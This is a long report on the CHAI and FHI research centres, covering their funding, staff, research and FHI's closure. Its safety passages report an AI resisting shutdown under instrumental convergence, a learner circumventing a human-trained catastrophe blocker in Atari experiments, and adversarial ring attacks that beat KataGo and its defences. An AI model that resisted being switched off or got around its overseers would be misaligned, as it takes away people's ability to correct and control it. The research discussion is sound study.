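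The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it, so its wins against KataGo show that a system can be far better than people on average and still fail in a way that a person would easily avoid. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

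KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary almost stopped winning. After more training it won 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

| Defence | What new attackers achieved |
|---|---|
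| More training on ring positions | Won 56% of games against the May 2024 KataGo at 65,536 steps, with a larger ring |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | Won 81% of games at 512 steps, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power |
| A different type of neural network | Beat it with ring attacks too |

The researchers also found a new attack, unrelated to rings, that won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 search steps. The defences made some attacks harder, particularly when KataGo searched more deeply, but a newly trained attacker could beat each of them. Go should be an easy case for defence, since the rules are fixed and an attacker can only place stones or pass. The result suggests that other AI systems may also be hard to defend, but it doesn't measure how often they would fail.

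CHAI deserves only part of the credit. The original attack paper had eleven authors, five of whom gave Berkeley as an affiliation, including Russell and Adam Gleave, who managed the project. Tony Wang, who invented the search method, was at MIT. The 2024 team worked at FAR.AI, Mila in Montreal and MIT. None of them was at Berkeley, since Gleave had finished his doctorate and taken the research with him.

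### Where the graduates went

CHAI's reports and website name 18 former doctoral students. The table gives the first job these sources record for each, which for some may not have been their first.

| Year | Universities | Companies | Non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) | | |
| 2018 | | Jaime Fisac (Waymo) | |
| 2020 | | Rohin Shah (DeepMind) | |
| 2021 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Thomas Gilbert (Cornell Tech), Vael Gates (Stanford) | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise) | |
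| 2022 | Smitha Milli (postdoc) | | Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) |
| 2022–23 | Paria Rashidinejad (Berkeley), Andrea Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon) | Michael Dennis (DeepMind) | Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |
| 2024 | | Olivia Watkins, Sam Toyer (OpenAI) | |
| Unclear | | Scott Emmons (DeepMind) | Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) |

Seven went to universities, seven to companies and four to non-profits. Four of the 18 have since moved, Fisac to Princeton, Milli to Meta, Gilbert to the company Hortus AI and Gates to FAR.AI. Five are now at universities, eight at companies and five at non-profits, according to the latest jobs in CHAI's *Our People* and the progress reports. The list is probably incomplete, and not everyone on it works on safety. Shah and Toyer joined safety teams, but Kurutach, for example, went to a driverless car company.

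The centre's 2022 report lists six students as finishing doctorates between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, but one of them, Karthika Mohan, was a postdoc, as CHAI (2021) had announced. For May 2022 to April 2023, Russell's 2023 report lists four doctorates and 32 papers by student researchers.

Four of the 18 became professors: Sadigh, Hadfield-Menell, Fisac and Bajcsy. Professors go on to train other researchers. At MIT, Hadfield-Menell supervised Julian Yocum, who joined CHAI as a doctoral student in 2024. At Stanford, Sadigh supervised Erdem Bıyık, who came to Berkeley as a postdoc and is now an assistant professor at the University of Southern California.

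Some CHAI professors also worked for AI companies. Abbeel was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, as the centre was starting, and Dragan joined Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead its safety and alignment work.

### Workshops and policy work

CHAI has held a workshop almost every year. More than 150 people attended the fifth, held online in June 2021. By 2023 the event had moved to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and it drew more than 200 people that year and again in 2024. Students, professors, company researchers and officials spend several days together at the workshop, the kind of contact Open Philanthropy hoped a centre would provide.

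Russell did much of the policy work himself. In the first half of 2023 he attended a meeting on AI at 10 Downing Street, spoke to the staff of several American senators and advised negotiators on the European Union's AI Act. According to his 2023 report, he played a major part in getting recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, classed as "high-risk" in that law. The European Parliament's draft classed them that way, but the final law in 2024 did not. Jonathan Stray, a CHAI scientist, co-wrote a brief to the US Supreme Court arguing that platforms' liability should depend on whether they contributed to harm, not on the type of algorithm they use. The brief came up in the oral arguments.

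It is hard to say how much any of this changed. Meetings are easy to count, and legislators hear from many experts.

### CHAI in 2026

CHAI is still running, and invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth workshop on 4–7 June 2026, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). The call for posters covered a much wider range than the four topics of 2016. It included assistance games and "provably beneficial AI", but also the safety of language models, interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained network), formal verification and AI governance.

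CHAI's website lists ten professors, including seven of the original eight, three administrative staff and about 20 doctoral students, the newest of whom started in autumn 2025. In 2022 the centre reported nine professors, five staff and roughly 25 doctoral students. Some of the website's entries are out of date, but CHAI seems to have stayed about the same size while the rest of the field has grown.

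Russell remains its public face. In February 2026 he warned that technology executives were playing "Russian roulette" with humanity (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). In October he commented on OpenAI's decision not to release a model, planned as GPT-6.1 Astra, that had raised worries about its goals. *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of his interview with The Information, reports that he called perfect alignment with people unattainable. He said he had first used the term "alignment" for AI's goals in 2014 and now regretted it, because it leads people to think the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want.

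This is close to what Russell, the centre's founder, has argued since 2016. A machine in an assistance game does not need exact information about what people want, and its uncertainty is part of what makes it safer. Russell now puts more emphasis on law. He wants governments to certify AI models before companies can sell them, as they do with airliners, and he criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leadership that would only slow development down.

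### What the centre itself caused

The assistance game would have existed without CHAI. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* came out in June 2016, two months before the grant, and other researchers had published a similar model in 2014. *The Off-Switch Game* followed in November 2016. Its acknowledgements list CHAI and Open Philanthropy, but also the Future of Life Institute, the NSF and a Berkeley research group on driving, and Hadfield-Menell had an NSF fellowship. Russell's group would probably have written the paper anyway, perhaps a little later.

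Start dates also reduce the number of graduates the centre can take credit for. CHAI's website lists a starting year for 13 of the 18, and eight of those began in 2016 or earlier. American universities choose their autumn doctoral students in the spring, so Berkeley had admitted all eight before the August 2016 grant. The first students CHAI could have attracted to Berkeley arrived in 2017. Even then, the centre did not always fund its students. Gleave, who started that year, says in his Foresight Institute biography that an Open Philanthropy fellowship funded his doctorate. The money came from the same foundation as CHAI's grant, but through a separate programme that gave students a broad mandate to choose their research.

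Counting papers has the same problem. CHAI claimed 54 papers for the 18 months to December 2021, including *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, whose benchmark became one of the best-known tests of language models. Its lead author, Hendrycks, was a CHAI student, but two of his co-authors were Berkeley professors with their own research groups, and he could well have written the paper without the centre.

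Shah's career is the best evidence for the other side. He began his doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer code, and moved to CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that AI safety mattered. His own university already had a group of supervisors and students working on the subject. He later joined DeepMind's safety team. Without CHAI he might have found another way into the field, but he would have had to look harder.

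The centre's influence is clearest in its annual workshops, its internships and its posts for engineers and policy researchers, which no single professor would have organised. At least two interns, Johannes Treutlein and Michelle Li, later returned as doctoral students. Russell was already well known, so he would have given lectures and advised governments without the centre, but he would have had fewer people to help him and fewer students to send into the field.

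## How FHI was funded from 2005 to 2021, and what it produced

FHI was about eleven years old when Open Philanthropy first funded it, and its best-known book had been out for two years. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) gives the most detailed account of its finances. Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, warns that his history is not unbiased. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* draws on interviews with former staff and appeared in Asterisk, a magazine that receives money from Open Philanthropy.

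### The first twelve years

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. Bostrom, a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty, asked the university's fundraisers to put a small part of the money into an institute that would study humanity's long-term prospects. He got enough to pay a few people for three years and hired three researchers, who did not have to teach. The Oxford Martin School, which distributes Martin's money, later extended the grant.

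Sandberg lists four sources of income for the years up to 2016:

| Source | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |

These add up to £4.16 million, with 60% from the Martin School and roughly 20% each from Amlin and private donors. The total is £4.39 million if the last line of the table excludes a further £225,000 that a private donor gave to the technology programme. Either way, the funding came to roughly £350,000 a year, enough for a few researchers. The true figure is somewhat higher because the list omits public research grants, including one from the European Union.

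The EU grant paid for FHI's first major project, which ran from 2006 to 2008. It studied human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or devices to improve healthy people's abilities. FHI and a neighbouring ethics centre took the part on memory and thinking. Sandberg recalls that the staff wrote the reports the funder wanted while protecting some time for questions they cared about more. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books. That is a lot for three researchers and a director, but some of it served the grants more than the institute's aims. Sandberg quotes someone at FHI who complained that, without enough unrestricted money, "we have to chase academic funding pots".

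FHI worked on enhancement partly because there was money for it, but Bostrom and Sandberg would probably have written about it anyway. Both had belonged to the Extropians, an online group that wanted to improve human biology and lengthen life. Around 2010 they turned to AI and other catastrophic risks, which had come to seem more urgent.

FHI's insurance research is a clearer case of a funder choosing the subject. Reinsurers such as Amlin insure other insurance companies, and the whole industry relies on a few models of disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes. If ten companies use the same model and it underestimates hurricane losses by 30%, all ten will run short of capital after the same storm. With ten different models, some would have set aside too much and others too little. FHI studied this danger for Amlin and helped to produce a scoring system for it in 2015. Sandberg found the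 work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to another Oxford institute. Amlin's money arrived between 2013 and 2016, so FHI was still doing research for a reinsurer when it published its famous book on the dangers of AI. Ough places the insurance work earlier, in FHI's first years.

### *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, which are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest of the book. A study group at FHI discussed his drafts and wrote papers of its own. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke and participants received an early manuscript. FHI then hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Stuart Russell gave the main lecture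 at another FHI conference in 2013, three years before he founded CHAI. Bostrom published the book as *Superintelligence* in 2014.

Much of the book's case for worry rests on two claims from a paper Bostrom published in 2012. The orthogonality thesis holds that a machine can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a very capable machine need not be kind or wise. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different goals would share some intermediate aims. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove theorems would both do better with more computers and electricity, and both would fail if someone switched them off. Either might therefore resist its owners even if it bore them no ill will.

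These claims show that a dangerous machine is possible, but not that anyone will build one. Eric Drexler, an engineer who joined FHI in 2011, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that companies could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from many specialised services, each with a limited task, and so had little need for a single machine pursuing its own goals. Sandberg thinks Drexler anticipated later developments, but this is only partly right. Companies do sell AI as a service, but they have also built general-purpose models and deployed them as agents.

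The book became a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. Many machine learning researchers dismissed the book as philosophy, so it seems to have influenced executives and donors sooner than the scientists whose work it was about.

In 2015 FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants, which Musk's gift had made possible. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on how to make decisions under deep uncertainty, where the usual advice to take precautions is little help. By early 2017 FHI was taking in about £1 million a year, nearly three times its earlier average.

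None of these grants paid for *Superintelligence*. The Martin School, Amlin and a few private donors supported FHI during the five years Bostrom spent writing it, longer than a single three-year grant would have lasted. The book was FHI's greatest success and is the best evidence that a small, long-term grant to a university centre can have a large effect, but it came before Open Philanthropy's money.

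### The 2017 grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) to FHI. FHI planned to add £1 million to its unrestricted reserves, which would cover about 16 months of spending instead of four. The remaining £620,452 was for new junior staff. Open Philanthropy treated this grant and a small one from September 2016 as a single decision. The 2016 grant had allowed FHI to hire Piers Millett, a specialist in biological threats.

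Nick Beckstead investigated the grant and was strongly in favour of it. He considered Bostrom an unusually original thinker and *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk anyone had written. One of his main hopes for the grant was that it would lead to more work from Bostrom. He was also impressed by the breadth of the other researchers and by their technical work with DeepMind, and he knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI. The institute was ready to spend the money immediately.

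Beckstead had ties to the institute he was assessing, having co-written at least two FHI reports in 2014, one of them for the insurance project. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), the foundation's public case for the grant, does not mention this connection. Knowing the institute from the inside probably helped him assess it, but readers should have been told about the connection so they could take it into account.

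The foundation published four reservations about FHI. It thought junior researchers might choose better projects, or do them better, with more guidance from a senior academic. FHI also had little experience of policy work, and its knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology was limited, which could reduce its credibility or lead it to miss important points. Millett and some recent recruits from machine learning were supposed to help with this.

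The most important reservation was that extra money would go mainly to people whose work mattered less than Bostrom's. He seemed to be responsible for a substantial share of FHI's most influential work, his own research already had funding, and he gave junior staff relatively little guidance. Each additional pound might therefore achieve less than the one before. This is hard to reconcile with Beckstead's hope that the grant would increase Bostrom's output. If Bostrom already had a salary and time to write, the money could help him only indirectly, for example by sparing him some fundraising.

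Open Philanthropy listed six questions to ask later, including whether the reserves had been useful, what the new staff had produced and whether FHI had won other grants. It does not appear to have published the answers.

### The 2018 award

Sixteen months later the foundation recommended a series of awards worth up to £13,428,434 over three years, more than eight times the 2017 grant. Together, the awards were the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy committed £6 million at the start and reserved the rest for recruiting staff, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018).

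The award was worth up to about £4.5 million a year, while FHI had been spending £1 million a year. Even the initial £6 million came to £2 million a year. FHI could collect the full amount only by growing very quickly, and the philosophy faculty had to approve new staff. Making the money conditional on hiring protected the donor from paying for empty posts. It also gave the faculty, which had not asked for a much larger FHI, considerable control over how much of the award FHI received.

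The awards covered AI, biological threats and "macrostrategy", FHI's name for studying how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the largest parts were for a training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt and keeping and attracting researchers in biosecurity and AI governance. The money would also pay for up to eight graduate students.

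This plan dealt with some of the earlier reservations. AI governance and biosecurity both called for policy work, and the training programme would give young researchers more structure. But FHI's dependence on Bostrom mattered more at this scale. Suppose, purely for illustration, that he produced half the value of FHI's work in 2017. If the rest of the staff then grew to four and a half times its size, with new hires as productive as the existing ones, total output would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.75 times the old level, for roughly four and a half times the money. That could still be an excellent use of a foundation's funds, and some recruits might turn out to be as good as Bostrom, but the foundation needed an argument for it.

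Beckstead again investigated the £13.4 million award. The public explanation for it is two short paragraphs, with no list of strengths, reservations or questions for later. The £1.6 million grant had received a much fuller public explanation.

### Later grants and the unspent money

Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | $115,652 | Hiring Piers Millett |
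| March 2017 | $1,995,425 | Reserves and junior staff |
| July 2018 | $12,250,810 | AI, biosecurity, macrostrategy and training |
| February 2020 | $939,263 | Doctoral students |
| May 2020 | $1,586,224 | Research Scholars Programme |
| 2021 | $3,121,861 over two years | Programmes for early-career researchers |
| August 2021 | $30,000 | Survey of economists about future growth |
| 2021 or later | $400,000 | Administration |

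The grants to FHI total $20.4 million, slightly more than the $19.6 million in listed grants to CHAI. The 2018 award makes up 60% of FHI's total. FHI spread the money over more subjects, so CHAI probably received more for AI safety itself.

For the doctoral places, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* refers readers to its earlier explanations and adds that a committee's combined judgements determined the amount. Open Philanthropy gave the same reason for the other large grants of 2020 and 2021. The references lead back to the 2017 case, which concerned a much smaller institute.

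The administrative grant went through a charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK, instead of through the university. In December 2022 the same charity received another £1.5 million for an Oxford office that FHI shared with several other organisations, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space*. Open Philanthropy had similarly used BERI to support CHAI without going through Berkeley.

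FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 award. Sandberg blames the philosophy faculty, which had few administrators to handle recruitment and later imposed a hiring freeze. He doesn't say how much went unspent, but Open Philanthropy committed only $12.25 million of the possible £13.4 million. That was worth roughly £9.3 million to £10.2 million at the exchange rates of the time, which left at least £3 million uncommitted. An earlier notice from Good Ventures shows that Open Philanthropy had already committed $12.07 million by September 2019, so it added only about $184,000 after that.

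Sandberg's "large part" may include the uncommitted £3 million or more, or money that Oxford had received but could not use, or both. Neither Oxford nor the foundation appears to have published how much was left at the end or who kept it.

Open Philanthropy granted another $5.6 million for students and young researchers in 2020 and 2021, which seems odd because FHI was struggling to use the money it already had. One possible reason is that the 2018 award paid for a limited number of students and covered the training programme only until 2021, so new groups needed funding beyond that year. The 2021 grant is harder to explain, because by then the freeze covered research scholars as well as ordinary staff. However, the faculty allowed occasional exceptions, and Open Philanthropy may have expected the freeze to end soon.

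### Staff and training

FHI grew from a director and three researchers to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. It also hosted interns, summer fellows and visitors, and the operations team had to fit desks into every available space. The 2017 and 2018 grants achieved Open Philanthropy's most direct aim, at least for a couple of years.

The Research Scholars Programme began in 2018 and gave young researchers two years at the institute to learn and try out topics. According to Sandberg, many applicants for FHI's ordinary jobs had seemed too attached to a narrow subject. A scholar could arrive without a fixed project and find one by talking to philosophers, biologists and computer scientists in the same building. FHI also began paying for doctoral students elsewhere in Oxford, in departments including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. Their own departments could give them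 regular supervision, which FHI had been poor at providing.

FHI used contracts of two or three years as trial periods because it was very hard to dismiss anyone from the university. By Sandberg's estimate, it then offered an extension to about 30% of the people it had hired. The arrangement let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates. It also meant that most recruits soon had to look for work elsewhere, which suited a funder who wanted to supply a whole field with researchers. But the turnover made it hard for FHI to build experienced teams.

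### Research on AI safety

In his early technical work, Armstrong tackled the same problem as CHAI's off-switch game, but he tried to make a robot indifferent to being switched off, rather than give it a reason to allow it as Russell's group did. Suppose a robot expects a reward of 10 if it finishes its present task and 4 if its owner changes the task. It gains 6 by stopping her. Armstrong's method, called utility indifference, gives the robot an extra 6 whenever she changes the task, so it gets 10 either way and has no reason to interfere. But an indifferent robot also has no reason to keep the switch in working order. Armstrong and three co-authors connected with MIRI examined this and other flaws in 2015 and did not find a complete solution.

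In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind studied how interruptions affect a machine that is still learning. For example, if a robot can sort boxes indoors or carry them in from outside, and its owner stops it outdoors whenever it rains, it may learn to stay indoors because its outdoor work so often ends early. Orseau and Armstrong showed that one standard learning method can avoid this bias and that another can avoid it with a small change. The paper appeared at a mainstream AI conference and came out of the partnership with DeepMind that Beckstead had praised.

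Another FHI result raised a problem for CHAI's approach. In 2018 Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that a machine cannot work out what people want from their behaviour unless it starts with some assumption about how they make mistakes. A woman who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or she may want to lose and choose her moves well. Her moves fit both explanations. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because the idea that she always does exactly what she wants is simpler than the truth. CHAI researchers replied the following year that a machine can learn a good deal in practice if it assumes that people usually come fairly close to getting what they want. Both arguments can be right, since the reply depends on an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary.

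Owain Evans led more experimental work. In 2017 he and three colleagues had a person watch a learning program play Atari video games for about four hours and block any action that would cause a "catastrophe". They trained a second program to take over the blocking. It prevented every catastrophe when these were easy to recognise, but in harder cases the learning program found ways around it. They concluded that the method would need far too much human labour in more complicated settings. In 2021 Evans also helped to create TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions. Larger language models tended to give more false answers than smaller ones, because they were better at imitating what people write. Ough reports that major developers still use the test.

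FHI's AI governance researchers studied how companies and countries would behave even if engineers could make AI safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, the danger grows with the number of teams and their hostility to one another. More surprisingly, it also grows as the teams learn more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that taking fewer precautions would put it ahead. The political scientist Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to start the Governance of AI Program, which became FHI's largest team before leaving Oxford in 2021. Its researchers wrote about China's AI industry and proposed a "windfall clause", under which companies would promise to share any extreme profits from AI.

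This is a respectable record, and it answers some of the doubts Open Philanthropy had about FHI's technical skill. But AI safety was only part of the institute's work, which also covered pandemics, mind uploading, ethics in an infinite universe and why nobody has found aliens. None of its later work on AI had an effect comparable to that of *Superintelligence*. This fits the prediction of diminishing returns but doesn't prove it, because the large grants had only about two years to take effect before the hiring freeze, and Bostrom had needed five years for one book.

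### Which ideas were FHI's own

Sandberg lists many concepts as FHI inventions, but his own footnotes date several of them to before the institute opened. Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in its modern sense in a 2002 paper, which also contains "differential technological development", the advice to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. His 2003 argument about "astronomical waste" is that, because the future could contain an enormous number of happy lives, reducing the risk of extinction matters much more than reaching that future quickly. These ideas predated James Martin's funding, which gave Bostrom and his colleagues time to develop and spread them.

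When Oxford announced the 2018 award, it credited FHI's researchers with originating or pioneering a dozen concepts, including nanotechnology and prediction markets. The claim is defensible only because it credits the researchers rather than the institute. Drexler had been writing about nanotechnology since the 1980s, and the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI associate, had worked on prediction markets long before FHI existed.

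Other ideas do belong to FHI. Bostrom's 2011 paper on information hazards classified the ways in which true information can do harm, such as instructions for making a pathogen. In 2016 he, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose releasing some research would be harmful, and each laboratory that has it runs an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that release is a good idea. With *n* laboratories, the chance that at least one will release it is

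1 − 0.9^*n*.

If each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 41% with five laboratories and 65% with ten, even though all of them mean well. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that people in this position defer to the group's judgement or, better, set up institutions that let them decide together.

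Some claims about FHI's influence need correcting. A 2021 paper by Jan Brauner and colleagues estimated how well government measures such as school closures worked against COVID-19. Sandberg ranks it among the ten papers from the journal *Science* that people have referred to most often. This cannot be true of academic citations, because the journal's most cited papers have tens of thousands and this one has far fewer. He may be thinking of attention in the press and on social media. Ough mentions that Jan Leike helped to create RLHF. Leike did so after his time at FHI, so the institute did not produce RLHF, though it may have encouraged his interest in safety.

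FHI's influence on politicians is easier to document. Eight people from FHI gave evidence or talks to the British parliament. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly in 2021. Few philosophers are quoted this way, but the quotation does not show that the government changed its plans.

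### Where the staff went

Former FHI staff have held senior positions throughout the field. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. Dafoe went to DeepMind. Katja Grace, who led the 2017 survey of AI researchers, co-founded AI Impacts. Armstrong co-founded a company that aims to build safe AI, and Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance. Jason Matheny became president of RAND, a large American research organisation that advises governments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator, became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

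FHI also supplied people to its main funder, Open Philanthropy. Dewey went on to handle several of Open Philanthropy's grants for CHAI, and Beckstead, who had written reports with FHI's staff, investigated its 2017 and 2018 grants to FHI. The field was so small that few other people had the right knowledge, but as a result much of the money for university centres was handled by people who had worked with one of them.

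FHI's training is harder to judge by its alumni than CHAI's, because there is no public list of everyone who passed through. Sandberg and Ough name the people who became prominent. Some of these, including Drexler and Ord, were already established when they joined, and others had short stays or part-time links. The scholars and doctoral students of 2018 to 2021 would be the fairest test of Open Philanthropy's grants, which paid for their places, but neither history records what became of most of them.

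## Why Oxford closed FHI

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, more than three years after the philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring. The university has never explained the decision in detail. Most of what outsiders know comes from former FHI staff, through Sandberg's final report, Ough's interviews and a few public comments. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to speak to Ough, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement about its research structures. The faculty may have had good reasons that it has not made public.

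### Trouble before the freeze

FHI's staff complained mostly about delays. Carrick Flynn, one of the administrators, once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account, after the funder and the university had both approved it. At five minutes an email, that is about 26 hours of work. The staff began jokingly using "the Oxford" as a unit for that amount of effort.

Hiring was slow too. According to Sandberg, FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy, and pressure to hire only people with conventional academic careers sometimes kept it from hiring members of under-represented groups. Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that the institute lost at least one recruit because the faculty took so long.

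The most serious delay came during the first wave of COVID-19. Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI that advised officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. He wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave, and a donor offered to pay. But part of the money would have gone to outside software engineers, which would have made the grant too difficult for the university to accept, so the expansion never happened. BERI had solved the same problem for CHAI by employing engineers itself.

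The faculty had its own complaints about FHI, whose staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly bill. These are small matters, but a British university has to search its staff's email when someone makes a freedom of information request, which is hard with private accounts. It also has a duty of care to employees who get into trouble abroad.

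Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who dealt with the faculty for four years as an FHI administrator in the early 2010s, wrote in an EA Forum discussion of Sandberg's report that Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship with Oxford was probably the biggest single cause of the closure. Ó hÉigeartaigh had partly repaired the relationship for a time. He also disliked FHI's habit of praising administrators for working extreme hours when it could have fixed what made those hours necessary. Flynn, in the same discussion, wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it", though he too regretted the damage that long hours did to his colleagues' health. Ó hÉigeartaigh left before the institute's rapid growth, so he can't say at first hand what went wrong in 2020, but his account shows that the trouble began years earlier and could be reduced with effort.

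Bostrom seems not to have tried very hard to get along with the philosophy faculty. He worked at night, spent little time with its philosophers, and valued concentration so much that his assistant Tanya Singh knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. He thought their cultures differed, because the faculty would replace a retiring specialist in ancient philosophy with another one, while FHI needed to change subjects quickly. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. As FHI won money with fewer conditions attached, it had less reason to write the papers the faculty respected.

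Several former staff think relations worsened when Timpson became chair in 2018. The £13.4 million award and FHI's new training programmes also came that year, so any chair would have had much more FHI administration to do.

Bostrom still saw some advantages in Oxford. In a 2018 poem he complained of its thousand emails and thousand rules, but added that "in this magisterial inefficiency there are spaces and hiding places" where unusual things could grow. In 2019, however, his staff made a shared list of things that might destroy the institute and voted on them. Many suggested "administrative headwinds", and some mentioned a hiring freeze, according to Ough. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were piling up.

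### The freeze

In late 2020 FHI had to stop hiring staff, taking on research scholars and raising money. The institute's closing statement says the faculty imposed the freezes on hiring and fundraising, while Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that Oxford meant to stifle the institute's work.

The ban on fundraising is the stranger of the two, because universities usually want as much outside money as possible. The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on Sandberg's report, called it "extremely unusual". It makes more sense if the faculty wanted to stop FHI from growing, since each new grant would have brought more posts and paperwork. In Britain, employees with two years' service can also qualify for redundancy pay when their fixed-term contracts expire without renewal, and FHI had dozens of people on such contracts.

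Those short contracts also made FHI vulnerable to a freeze, because the faculty could shrink it by waiting for contracts to end. Suppose an institute has 40 people on three-year contracts that end at different times, and it extends 30% of them, as Sandberg estimates FHI did. About 13 contracts end each year and nine people leave. If the institute can't replace them, it loses nearly a quarter of its staff in the first year. A department of 40 people who each stay for forty years loses about one person a year.

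FHI shrank quickly. The faculty allowed a few negotiated exceptions, but the AI governance team left in 2021, and by June 2022 the headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. Singh, who had sometimes worked 22-hour days to keep the institute running, left that month, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. During 2022 FHI also lost the ability to update its website.

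The pandemic does not explain the freeze, although many universities cut recruitment in 2020. The University of Oxford's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, the philosophy faculty's submission to a 2021 national research assessment, describes the opening of an Institute for Ethics in AI in September 2020. The faculty had already recruited six people for it and planned several more appointments. The freeze on FHI also lasted well beyond the pandemic.

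In the same submission, the faculty praised FHI for its research income and training, and promised to develop its links with computer science, international relations and the biosciences. It wrote this at about the time it was stopping FHI from hiring. The assessment helps determine how much public money a university receives, so the faculty had good reason to promote its centres and hide a quarrel with one of them. Still, the submission is one of the few accounts of FHI that the faculty has published, and it contains no objection to the institute's subject or the quality of its research.

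### Lobbying, a letter and plans to leave

FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor, who runs the university, that the institute should have more autonomy. FHI's staff told Ough that the approach was not well received. Ough gives no exact date for it but places it before August 2021.

Oxford might understandably have objected. Academics worry about donors who want a say in how a university runs itself, and Open Philanthropy, which had promised FHI millions, was asking the vice-chancellor to loosen a faculty's control over its own staff. The foundation had a reasonable interest in getting its grant spent. But the request bypassed the people whose cooperation FHI needed most, and it may have made the faculty think that FHI answered to its funder first.

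Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some of FHI's allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put little effort into communicating with staff. Cotton-Barratt also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the relationship with the university, and that the institute had suffered for it.

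This letter is probably the best evidence that FHI's management contributed to its problems. Cotton-Barratt had led one of FHI's largest programmes, and he wrote the letter almost three years before the closure, when he still hoped FHI could improve. He also admired Bostrom and had no obvious reason to defend the faculty. Someone later passed the letter to the faculty, which Cotton-Barratt had not intended. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but "set us back administratively by about a year".

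FHI's senior staff considered several ways out:

- Bostrom could keep control of the research and hand management to a chief executive.
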